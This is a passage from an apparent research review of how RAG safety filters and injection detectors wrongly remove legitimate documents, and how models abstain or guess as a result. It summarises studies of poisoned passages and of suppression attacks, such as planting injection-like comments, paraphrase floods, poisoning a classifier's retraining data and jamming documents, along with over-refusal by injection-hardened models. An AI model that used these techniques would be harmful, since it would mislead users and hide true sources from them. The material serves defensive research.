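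One question was how many armour points a horse gets from copper armour, which the old wiki doesn't mention. The correct answer is four. Gemma 4 31B abstained on the grounds that its passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, made up the number eight. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore give zero points.

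Thakur and colleagues call this last response a premise denial and count it separately from abstention because it is a claim the model cannot check. Without retrieval, switching on the reasoning mode lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that offered the choice, by 14 percentage points on average, and most of the lost abstentions became denials.

When filtering removes a document, the model may treat the missing information as evidence that there was nothing to report. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing. This error is a particular concern for questions about security flaws, because a model could easily take the lack of any mention to mean "no known flaw," and that answer would leave the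 user at risk.

Models also differ in how they respond when retrieval fails. *The RAT* (2026), a statistical study of 27 RAG configurations, found that Gemma3 and Qwen3.5 abstained much more often when retrieval failed than when it succeeded, while Apertus showed a far less clear difference. The same filter could therefore lead to abstentions in one product and confident errors in another.

An abstention does not prove that a document was missing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traced the failures of one commercial product in pilot runs and found that a third were abstentions on questions whose answer was in the retrieved text. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 25.9% of answerable tasks, GPT-5 on 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.6%. These models date from 2025, but their rates differ so much that a user could learn little from a single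 abstention.

### How leftover text invites a guess

Other experiments found models far less willing to abstain. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites a result from Joren and colleagues (2025), in which one model's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Chen, Hua and Xiao tested 12 models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if its documents lacked the answer, and gave it 300 questions with sufficient documents and 300 without. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have declined, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions that their documents did answer.

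*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), published at about the same time, seems to contradict this. Setiawan tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, replacing every passage that held the answer with other highly ranked passages that did not. When he told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered no more than 3% of the questions.

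The text that remained is a likely explanation for the difference. Setiawan removed all the supporting passages, while Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place. One of their examples asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. The full set of passages names him as Bong Joon-ho and gives his year of birth. The insufficient set still names him but replaces the passage about his birth with one about an award the film won in 2019. A model can easily combine the name and the date into an answer. Other cases used questions that people had written to sound answerable from a passage that lacked the answer. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in the test by Chen and colleagues answered between 61.3% and 82.7% of the insufficient cases.

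The format of the reply may also have mattered. Setiawan's models had to fill in a form, choosing "answer" or "abstain" in the first field before they could write anything else. The models in the other test wrote a short reply without a form. Neither paper measures how much each difference contributed.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) provide direct evidence in *CLADE* that partial information encourages guessing. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which disease a drug treats, with "Not enough information to tell" as one of the options. For 130 questions, they made two edited versions of the page that named the disease. One version omitted every sentence that mentioned the disease, and the other kept those sentences but replaced the disease with its broader family, such as "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia". With the family name, the abstention rate was 17.4 percentage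 points lower than with the deletion, and the rate of wrong answers was 5.1 points higher.

Explicit instructions to abstain worked poorly. When Rayeed and colleagues told the models to abstain if a page named only a broad category, abstention rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that gave the exact answer. A 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate on the vague pages than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

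A filter that cuts passages and keeps the rest of the page preserves more legitimate content than one that removes the whole page, but it can leave just enough text to support a confident mistake. Suppose a sanitiser removes the reprinted commands from the researcher's article, and with them the only sentence that gives the affected model number. The model can still read that some of the manufacturer's routers have a back door, and it may well guess whether the user's router is one of them. It would have abstained if the filter had removed the whole article.

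Searching again can have a similar effect, because it brings in more text that is related to the question without answering it. Thakur and colleagues let their models judge whether the first five passages were enough and request up to two more rounds of retrieval. Compared with a single retrieval, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered abstention, and a search that rewrote the question and reranked the results lowered it in all 12 models tested. An agent that keeps searching after a filter has removed the key document may therefore become more confident without getting closer to the answer.

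These findings are compatible with the earlier finding that a single retrieval usually raised abstention. The *Minecraft* questions name items that the old wiki doesn't contain, which may make the first gap easy to notice. A question about a familiar router lacks that clue because the router's name appears on every page.

### When the wrong document is all that remains

In the worst case, a filter removes the true document and leaves a false one. A classifier that looks for commands could easily remove the researcher's article and pass a poisoned one that simply states that the router is safe.

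Setiawan tested this situation with 532 of the questions. For each, he replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong answer of the same type. For example, he changed the name in a passage about the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of the text unchanged. He then placed the edited passage among four that did not contain the answer. The models had the same instruction to abstain as before, but they now answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

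On average, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, so users received the false answer to roughly a quarter of all the questions. Only 3% of the answers were correct. The instruction to abstain failed because it told the models to check whether the context contained enough information, and a fluent false passage appears to contain enough. The models did better on HotpotQA, possibly because changing one name often broke the link between the two facts needed to answer a question.

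Asking the models to reason first lowered the average answer rate only from 41.6% to 37.8%. In a more drastic check, the model answered a second time without documents and abstained if it was confident in an answer that conflicted with the first. This reduced the rate to 13.3%, but the model also abstained on about half of the questions it had previously answered correctly from good documents.

Cruder falsehoods did less damage. Fasolino corrupted retrieved passages with simple rules, such as swapping a place name or inserting "never". When all three passages in the input were false, 72.0% of previously correct answers were no longer correct, but the model repeated a planted error in only 15.2% of cases and abstained in 62.9%. Setiawan chose replacements that fit the passage, which is closer to what a competent attacker would do.

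Neither experiment shows how much of the harm comes from removing the true document, because Setiawan did not test a version in which the true and false passages appear together. *LIT-RAGBench* suggests that including both could make a large difference for some models. When its documents contradicted each other, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction in every task and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source. If a filter removes one side of the contradiction, Claude can no longer detect it.

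Keeping documents from both sides may not be enough to stop weaker models from following the wrong one. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations about health, finance and other high-stakes subjects, where true and misleading documents accumulated over four turns. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the contradiction in 51% of cases, yet an automated judge rated 67% of its final recommendations as dangerous. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in only 12% of cases, and the judge rated 18% of its recommendations as dangerous. The judge agreed poorly with human raters and overestimated the danger by a factor of two or more, so the percentages are unreliable. Human labels did support the main finding that a model can point out a conflict and still follow the wrong document.

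### When filtering improves the answer

Removing documents can also improve an answer, as Choudhary and colleagues' filter did for Llama 2. A larger test used harmful content rather than false facts. In *ShieldRAG*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues trained a retriever to score documents for toxicity as well as relevance, and to discard those beyond a threshold. They then planted toxic documents written to rank highly in searches, which made up 0.05% of the collection.

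Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 9.4% under the attack and returned to 42.1% with the filter. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 39.6% and returned to 62.8%. GPT-4o's fell less, from 63.3% to 57.1%, and rose to 64.7% with the filter, slightly above where it started. Toxic passages can lower accuracy without changing any facts, because a model that reads one may refuse a reasonable question that it would answer if the passage were filtered out.

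The filter also seems to have kept most of the useful documents. On three of the four question sets, the search returned a correct document in its top five at least as often as it had before the attack. On the fourth, the rate fell from 52.5% to 50.5%. But the accuracy figures cover only performance under attack, so they don't show how much the filter would lower accuracy when there are no toxic documents to remove, which is probably the case for most systems most of the time.

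Yu and colleagues found much less benefit. In their single-question tests, about half of the five retrieved documents contained misleading evidence, and filters applied after retrieval changed the rate of dangerous answers by only about five percentage points. The misleading documents had moved that rate by no more than seven points, which left little for the filters to correct. The tests could also have missed a modest benefit because their judge was so unreliable.

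Whether a filter improves answers overall therefore depends on how often attacks reach the system and how often the filter removes a page that the answer needed. Filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.7 points on questions under attack, while losing every page with the answer lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy by 12.5 points on Natural Questions. If both figures held for one system and one question in a hundred were under attack, the gain and loss would cancel out when the filter removed the needed pages for about 0.6% of all questions. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different models and tests. Accuracy scores also leave out a major benefit of filtering, which is that it can stop an injection from stealing private files.

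## How often filters remove legitimate documents

### What a 5% false-positive rate does

A false-positive rate of 5% can affect a large share of questions, because it applies to each document and a question usually retrieves several. If a system retrieves ten legitimate documents and the filter's errors are independent, all ten pass the filter with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of questions lose at least one. The share is 23% with five documents per question and 64% with twenty.

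Most of the documents that a filter removes may be legitimate, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of retrieved documents are malicious, and that the filter removes 95% of those and 5% of legitimate documents. Out of 10,000 documents, it removes 95 malicious ones and 495 legitimate ones, so 84% of the documents it removes are legitimate. A false-positive rate of 1% would reduce that share only to 51%, and a rate of 0.1% would reduce it to 9%.

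The 1% is an assumption, and the real share differs greatly between questions. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) planted malicious passages that made up about 2% of each document collection they tested. Because attackers write such passages to match particular questions, the passages made up between 9% and 75% of the documents retrieved for those questions. Most removals may therefore be correct when a question is under attack, but otherwise any document removed as an attack is removed by mistake.

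A filter's mistakes also tend to cluster. Documents retrieved for the same question share a subject and a vocabulary, so a filter that wrongly flags one security article will probably flag the next one too. Clustering concentrates the losses in fewer questions without changing the average, which is still half a document per question in the example with ten documents. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 41% of the documents for one question in ten and 1% for all the others, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. The share of questions that lose anything falls from 40% to about 19%, but the questions with the 41% rate lose four of their ten documents on average. At the extreme, 5% of questions lose every document and the rest lose none. The argument that other pages will make up for a lost one is therefore much weaker when mistakes cluster than when they are scattered.

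In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) collected the harmless text that tools return in AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel and banking tasks for AI agents. Two older detectors wrongly flagged nearly the same share of these outputs, 31.9% for Prompt Guard 1 and 30.1% for ProtectAI v2. Yet Prompt Guard 1 flagged at least one output in 53.6% of the tasks, and ProtectAI v2 did so in 69.1%. Both detectors read the same text, so the difference must come from how their mistakes were spread across tasks.

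### Filters against poisoning

Researchers often leave out the false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. Readers of those papers can learn how many attacks a filter stops but not how many legitimate documents it removes.

Kumar and Sahaym then ran several filters on the same retrieved documents. The table shows the percentage of legitimate documents that each filter removed from four collections: general knowledge, medical abstracts, financial reports and contracts.

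| Filter | General | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Duplicate removal | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| RAGDefender | 2.5 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| RAGuard | 6.5 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| DRS | 15.4 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9 | 1.4 | 66.5 | 14.7 | 24.4 |
| Contradiction check | 45.8 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 42.0 |

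RAGuard compares the perplexity of a text's two halves, and the contradiction check is a version of Shen and colleagues' method. DRS looks for documents whose embeddings are unusual in ways that clean documents' embeddings rarely are. TrustRAG's first stage looks for groups of very similar passages, since attackers often plant several versions of the same text. It has trouble with financial reports, probably because they repeat a lot of standard wording. Simple duplicate removal also removed 15.0% of the financial documents and almost none of the others.

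A filter can remove few legitimate documents and still fail to catch planted ones. The perplexity threshold removed almost no legitimate documents, but it also removed none of the planted passages in the general and financial collections.

The study is small. Each figure comes from 40 questions, and the collections held between 21,000 and about 34,000 documents, while research in this field commonly uses one to ten million. Kumar and Sahaym also wrote their own versions of most of the filters. When they ran the original code for two filters on the general collection, TrustRAG removed 12.2% of the legitimate passages and RAGDefender removed 5.2%. These results are close enough to those in the table to suggest that the table's figures are roughly right.

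The 42.0% for the contradiction check comes from a test in which the attack planted five passages per question among ten candidates, so up to half of the documents could be malicious. Shen and colleagues' guarantee covers attackers who control at most a fifth. When attackers control half, their documents can form the largest consistent group, and the check then removes the legitimate documents that contradict it. The rate could be much lower when nobody is attacking, although legitimate pages can contradict each other too, as they do about the router.

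A filter can miss its target false-positive rate. RAGuard's settings imply a rate of at most 10%, and its actual rate was 9.8%. DRS had a target of 1%, but its actual rate was 10.3%. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported that DRS removed 94.5% of legitimate medical documents. They later traced this to their own error in calibrating the filter on 199 clean documents, too few for a method that works with 384 numbers per document. With more clean documents, the rate fell to 3.5%. An operator could easily make the same error, and a count of missed attacks would not reveal it, because a filter that removes nearly everything misses very few attacks.

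When authors report how often their own filter removes legitimate documents, the rate isn't always low. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the published rate for Choudhary and colleagues' attention filter is between 5% and 45%.

### Filters against injections

Injection detectors vary even more. Across the 15 detectors in Liu's study, false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs ran from zero to over 90%. A single detector can also have very different rates on different kinds of text. One example is ProtectAI v2, which several researchers have tested. Liu ran it on ordinary documents and on the outputs of agents' tools. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested it on harmless prompts about security and AI. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested it on harmless requests to assistants, on subjects such as travel and programming, with added words that often occur in attacks.

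| Harmless text | Share flagged by ProtectAI v2 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| Documentation of software projects | 9.8% | Liu |
| Prompts about security and AI | 21.6% | Shire and Kim |
| Programming requests with attack-like words | 27.1% | Kholkar and Ahuja |
| Tool outputs in AgentDojo | 30.1% | Liu |
| Customer-service records | 66.9% | Liu |
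| Travel requests with attack-like words | 82.3% | Kholkar and Ahuja |

An operator who tested this detector on web pages and emails would expect about one mistake in a hundred documents, but could then find that it blocks two out of three customer records. Liu therefore advises operators to measure the error rate on the text their own system will handle.

Newer detectors do far better on ordinary text. Both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's two agent benchmarks. Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs, two 2026 detectors designed for agents, flagged less than 1%. All of them still caught more than half of the injections at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. High false-positive rates on routine records are therefore avoidable, at least against the fixed attacks in these benchmarks.

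The rate of false alarms on retrieved documents also depends on the detector. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that, in its tests, Prompt-Guard-86M flagged 69.0% of the harmless text, a ProtectAI classifier flagged 7.0%, and a list of text patterns flagged 12.9%. Prompt-Guard-86M receives the document without the user's question, so a manual that says "open the settings and delete the old key" looks much like an attacker's instructions.

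Large general-purpose models also flag harmless web pages when used as detectors. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 19% to 28% of them, depending on how the test presented the page. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but it must have missed more attacks, because it scored slightly lower on F1, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

Some of these errors are easy to fix. PIGuard, another detector, flagged 24.6% of software documentation when the text included web markup, badges and links, and 5.6% after Liu removed them. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut the share it flagged from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many injections. An operator can remove such text from the copy the detector reads and still give the model the original document.

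### Why harmless text looks like an attack

Many detectors react to particular words. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) demonstrated this with a test set called NotInject. The researchers compared how common each word was in known attacks and in ordinary requests, then had a language model and three people with security expertise discard the poor candidates, leaving 113 trigger words. A language model wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked them by hand. All four open-source detectors they tried flagged more than 40% of the sentences. ProtectAI v2 flagged a user's question about whether they could ignore a warning in their code, and it had focused almost entirely on the word "ignore".

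*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested the effect of such words more directly. Adding a single trigger word to a harmless input raised refusals by 40–50%, while comparable words that were not triggers had no such effect. If "ignore" appears mostly in the attack examples in a detector's training data, the detector can score well on that data by flagging the word.

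Li and Liu tried to train their own detector to stop flagging harmless text because it contained particular words. They tested the detector on each word and word fragment in its vocabulary to find which ones it flagged as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences using those fragments and added them to the training data. The new version, InjecGuard, did much better on NotInject. But Liu found that it gives the same scores as PIGuard, which flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo. One of these was a bank's message that read "Password updated", which PIGuard scored at 1.00, the highest possible score.

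Kholkar and Ahuja found the same pattern with CaptureGuard, a detector they trained on harmless requests of the kind used in their test. It flagged no more than 2.1% of the requests in that test, but about 21% on NotInject.

Shire and Kim studied why such fixes fail to generalize. They assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system instructions or the behaviour of AI models, taking 872 from public collections and writing the other 600 to be difficult. Their most accurate detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts but 31.4% of the security prompts from public collections. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated the errors on the prompts they had written but left most of the errors on the public ones, so a developer who tested only on the first group would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

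Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either. In one of Shire and Kim's training runs, the detector gave 32.1% of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more, and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less, with few in between. In the earlier example, the researcher's article about the router scored 0.62, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 didn't remove it. These results suggest that a real detector might well score such an article above 0.9, and a threshold high enough to keep it would also let many attacks through. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, and none kept the error rate on the public security prompts below 10% while still detecting attacks accurately.

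Simple keyword rules also flag harmless text. Shire and Kim's own rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts.

Filters that judge a question or an answer can also be unstable because adding harmless documents to their input can change their verdicts. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues gave five safety models a user's harmful question, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the verdict on the question in about 11% of cases. When the models judged answers instead, the passages changed about 8% of the verdicts.

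With retrieved passages attached, most of the changed verdicts on harmful questions went from "unsafe" to "safe", and false positives on harmless questions fell overall, so these results are not evidence that documents cause more blocking. The passages changed about 14% of verdicts on 1,569 harmless questions, and roughly two thirds of those changes corrected an earlier mistake. But roughly one harmless question in twenty was judged safe on its own and unsafe once the passages were attached. Whether a system blocks a harmless question can therefore depend on which pages the search returned.

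### Models that refuse

Developers can also train the answering model to resist injections, but this training also causes false positives. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested models trained with two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless technical texts that used phrases such as "override timeout settings". The models refused between 25% and 71% of these texts, while the same models without the training refused none. A later version from Meta, which gives untrusted text a separate role in the input, refused almost none, so the problem comes from particular training methods and not from training models to resist injections in general.

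These refusals aren't silent filtering, because the model has read the text and the user can see that it refused. Figures for such models shouldn't be averaged with figures for filters, even though the models and filters react to the same words.

### Which sources lose most

The clearest evidence concerns writing about security. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested detectors on 2,386 harmless documents that discuss or quote attacks, including white papers and security testers' reports. A simple word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of them at its normal threshold and 12.3% at a stricter one. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% of them, though it had flagged none of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests. The larger version flagged 15.2% of Shire and Kim's security prompts. Newer detectors thus rarely flag routine text by mistake, but they still often flag the kind of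 page a user needs when asking about a vulnerable router.

Both test sets consist of deliberately chosen difficult cases, so their rates are a poor guide to how often filters remove legitimate documents overall. Shire and Kim also tested prompts rather than retrieved pages. But a question about a security flaw will retrieve mostly security pages, and for that question the rate on difficult cases may be the relevant one.

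Some filters may disadvantage medical sources, but the studies don't show a general bias against them. Two of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged almost none of 250 ordinary medical texts. TrustRAG's first stage removed fewer medical documents than any other kind, while RAGuard removed slightly more. In Kholkar and Ahuja's tests with added trigger words, GPT-4o made the most mistakes on questions about Covid (13.2%) and the fewest on programming (2.6%). ProtectAI v2 flagged 43.3% of the Covid questions, the same share as for films.

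Shire and Kim's same two detectors flagged about 25% of the ordinary legal texts, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Both detectors had much lower rates on medicine, finance and computer code. For one detector, the rate on legal texts varied widely between training runs, so its average is imprecise.

There is only indirect evidence of how often filters remove reporting on extremism. An article that quotes a recruitment message, like one that quotes an injection, contains dangerous words that the author is only describing. The filter that might remove it would usually be one for hateful or violent content. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on harmless prompts that sound alarming, like a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard blocked about 23% of them and Llama Guard 3 about 5%. It is reasonable to expect similar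 mistakes with journalism about extremism, but these results can't show how often they happen.

Even less is known about how often filters remove documents in minority dialects. *PIDS-Bench* covers only English, and neither it nor *CAPTURE* has a category for dialects. The concern comes from how some filters work. A language model trained on little text in a dialect will probably predict it poorly, so a perplexity filter might remove it. RAGuard might accept a page written entirely in dialect, because its two halves are alike, but flag a news story that begins in standard English and ends with a long interview in dialect. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running a filter on the same content in standard English and in dialect.

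### When blocking is worth it

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a document is an attack, M the cost of missing an attack, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate document. Letting the document through costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × B. Blocking is at least as good when

(1 − p) × B ≤ p × M

If r stands for M ÷ B, dividing both sides by B gives 1 − p ≤ p × r, and therefore

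p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

Kumar and Sahaym use this rule and credit it to earlier work by Elkan. If the two errors are equally harmful, r is 1 and the filter should block at a probability of 50%. If a miss is five times as harmful as the other error, the threshold is 17%. At r = 20 it is about 5%, so the filter should block a document even when there is a 95% chance that it is legitimate.

A filter can therefore be worthwhile even if most of its removals are mistakes. The filter in the opening example stopped 95 attacks and wrongly removed 495 documents, so it is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 5.2 times as much harm as a wrongly removed document. That seems very likely for an assistant that can read private files and send email, but it is less obvious for one that only answers general questions.

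The rule uses the true probability that a document is an attack, which a detector's score often doesn't match. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless documents, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. If only 1% of the documents in real use are attacks, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1%. With r = 20, the filter should then block at a score of about 0.83. An operator who applied the formula directly to the score would block at 0.05 and remove far too many documents. Lek and colleagues also found that several leading safety classifiers are often wrong when their confidence is high, which makes their scores even harder to convert into probabilities.

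If 1% of documents are attacks and r is above 99, meaning a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false block, the threshold falls below 1%, so the filter should block any document unless it has evidence that the document is safe. An operator in that position would do better to make misses less harmful, for example by requiring the user to confirm before the assistant sends anything. That lowers r, so the filter can let more documents through.

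The harm from wrongly blocking a page also depends on whether other pages give the same fact. The threshold for blocking should be higher for the only page that describes a router's flaw than for one of six duplicates, but a filter with a single threshold treats them the same.

A reliable second check would save many legitimate documents if it used few resources. Suppose a false block counts as a loss of 1, a missed attack as 20, and each second check as 0.5. Checking then gives the lowest expected loss for any document whose probability of being an attack is between 2.5% and 50%. Without the check, the filter would have to block documents across most of that range. A slower but better classifier could perform the check if it rarely made mistakes.

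Kumar and Sahaym also propose adjusting the blocking threshold to each source's record. With r = 20, their formula would block a document from the most trusted sources only if its probability of being malicious was above about 17%. For the least trusted sources, the threshold would be 0.25%. This could protect an established security researcher whose articles are full of attack commands. Their experiment couldn't show whether the adjustment works, because the source names revealed exactly which documents were malicious.

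### How silence distorts the cost

To use the rule, an operator has to estimate the harm from both kinds of error, but silent filtering hides the harm from false blocks. A missed attack can lead to stolen files, complaints and news coverage, while a false block makes an answer somewhat worse. If nobody tells the user and the publisher about the removal, they have no reason to complain. The operator may then conclude that false blocks do little harm, even though nobody was in a position to report it.

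Suppose a missed attack does four times as much harm as a false block, so the filter should block any document with more than a 20% chance of being an attack. If the operator hears about only one false block in ten and judges the harm from those alone, a missed attack appears 40 times as harmful as a false block, and the threshold drops to 2.4%. The filter then removes more legitimate documents, and the operator still hears about only a tenth of them.

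Operators who log removed documents can estimate what share of the removals were mistakes by having people read a random sample. To find the false-positive rate, they also need to know how many legitimate documents passed the filter. They can measure how the mistakes affected the answers only by rerunning the questions with the wrongly removed documents restored.

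## How an outsider can make a filter suppress a legitimate source

Some people would benefit from a false positive and may try to cause one. In a suppression attack, an outsider tries to make a filter remove a legitimate source or block an answer. This is an attack on availability because the attacker wants true material to go unread. Poisoning, by contrast, is meant to make readers believe something false.

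In the router example, a shop with unsold stock or a criminal exploiting the flaw might want AI systems to stop reading the security researcher's article. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) suggest other motives in *Machine Against the RAG*. A business could keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, a person could hide news of a criminal record, and an employee could hide customers' complaints.

Suppression can leave less evidence than poisoning. Once the filter removes the article, the model may read only legitimate pages and give a wrong answer that contains nothing the attacker wrote. Defences rarely allow for this. Shen and colleagues argue that a successful attack must end in a malicious answer, so the attacker's document has to contradict the legitimate ones, which makes it detectable. Their argument doesn't cover an attacker who only wants an article to disappear. *The Landscape of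 Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed defences against injection and found none that protects availability.

### What the attacker needs

The access an attacker needs depends on the target:

- To suppress one document, the attacker must be able to add text to the page, for example in its comments, or to publish other pages that the search returns alongside it.
- To suppress one publisher, the attacker must change something that carries over from one question to the next, such as the publisher's trust score or the examples used to train the filter.
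- To block a whole answer, the attacker may need only one planted document that the search returns for that question.

An outsider can make a filter suppress a legitimate source without the publisher's password or access to the operator's servers. Most published experiments concern blocked answers, which are easy to count and noticeable to users.

### Making a true page look dangerous

Many pages include text that their owner didn't write, such as comments, reviews and wiki edits. If somebody adds a comment that looks like an injection, and the retriever returns the article and its comments as one document, a filter that drops whole documents will remove the article along with the comment. Harmless text that resembles instructions caused most of the false positives in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). An article that reprints back-door commands may already be close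 to the filter's threshold, so one comment could be enough to get it removed.

The usual error rates would not reveal this attack, because the page does contain suspicious text. A benchmark could count its removal as a correct detection, and the operator's log would record it as a stopped attack.

No published study appears to have measured how often this works against a document filter. The closest study, *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of planting text in software projects that an AI coding agent was working on. The agent's safety check rated none of its actions as high-risk without the planted text, but with the text it produced false alarms that would have blocked legitimate work.

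An attacker can also leave the page alone and change the documents around it. Agreement filters discard what *InceptionRAG* (2026) calls "conflicting outlier passages". *RAGSentinel* (2026) also treats outliers as poisoned, and its guarantee holds only if most of the documents are unpoisoned. If enough planted pages contradict a true article, the article becomes the outlier. This probably explains why the contradiction check removed so many legitimate documents in Kumar and Sahaym's tests, although those removals were a side effect of attacks meant to spread false answers. On the router question, the outdated pages already make the true article an outlier, so an attacker would need to do little more.

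Other filters, such as TrustRAG's first stage, have the opposite weakness, because they remove documents that agree too closely. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for groups of three or more similar documents, scores each group by its size, the similarity of its documents and their relevance to the question, and removes the group with the highest score. The researchers also tested the filter without an attack. It removed 11.4% of ordinary documents, and the model answered 90% of the questions correctly. When they added paraphrases of the correct passages, the filter removed 35.6% of the documents and accuracy fell to 72%.

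An outsider could therefore suppress a true claim by repeating it in other words, without publishing anything false. Jiao and colleagues ran this test to stress their own filter and did not try to remove a particular page. They acknowledge that distinguishing coordinated attacks from legitimate agreement remains an unsolved problem.

When near-identical copies were added, the filter removed 27.2% of the documents, but accuracy stayed at 90% because the filter keeps one copy of each text, whichever the search ranked higher. If somebody else's copy outranks the original, the filter will remove the original, and the answer will be correct but will cite the copy. The copy's owner could later change its text.

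### Turning a filter against a publisher

If a filter keeps a record of each source's reliability, an attacker could do lasting harm to a source by damaging its record. Under the formula proposed by Kumar and Sahaym, a page with a 5% chance of being an attack would pass if it came from one of the most trusted sources, but not if it came from one of the least trusted. An outsider might lower a site's score by leaving suspicious comments across it or by filing false reports of abuse. If each removal counts against the site, the damage will also grow by itself, since a lower score leads to more removals. This attack follows from how such scores work, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

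Experimental evidence suggests that an outsider can attack a classifier through its training data. Some operators collect new attacks, use a language model to generate variations, and retrain their classifier on the results. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) say in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic's safeguards use this approach. An outsider can add to the training data by attacking the system. In a simulation with Llama Guard 4, the researchers used tampered attacks to get harmless questions labelled "unsafe" into the training data, where they made up only 1% of the total.

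Across five target subjects, including law and econometrics, the retrained classifier wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of questions on the target subject and 4.7% of questions on other subjects. When the target was the name "ChatGPT", the classifier flagged 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT and less than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. Huang and colleagues point out that a company could use this attack against a competitor, and that the operator is less likely to notice a narrow target. If one question in a hundred mentions the name, the attack raises the overall false-positive rate by only about one percentage point.

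This classifier checked users' questions, so its mistakes would block whole answers. A similar attack might train a document filter to drop every page about a certain company if the filter is retrained on new attacks, as Google's is. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack.

### Blocking the whole answer

In their jamming study, Shafran and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add and edit one document and query the system, but couldn't see the other documents and didn't know which model the system used. They took 100 questions from each of two collections and planted one document per question. Six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters then failed to answer 28% to 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model and the settings. The models typically replied that they lacked information or that an answer would be unsafe. Users see such replies often and can't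 fact-check them.

Creating each document for the attack took an average of 160 rounds of trial and error, or roughly 5,000 queries to the system. Documents made for the smaller models didn't transfer well to eight larger ones, where they blocked no more than 13% of the questions. Documents made specifically for GPT-4o blocked one of ten questions, and those made for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each blocked three of ten, but ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

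In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues studied an attacker with less access, who can plant text but can't query the model or read the other documents. The planted text triggers the model's safety training, so that it refuses a harmless question. One text can sometimes block several related questions. They tested eight models on thousands of questions from three sets. GPT-4 refused 79% of the HotpotQA questions but about 25% in each of the other two sets. These models are now old, and neither study shows how a current frontier model would react.

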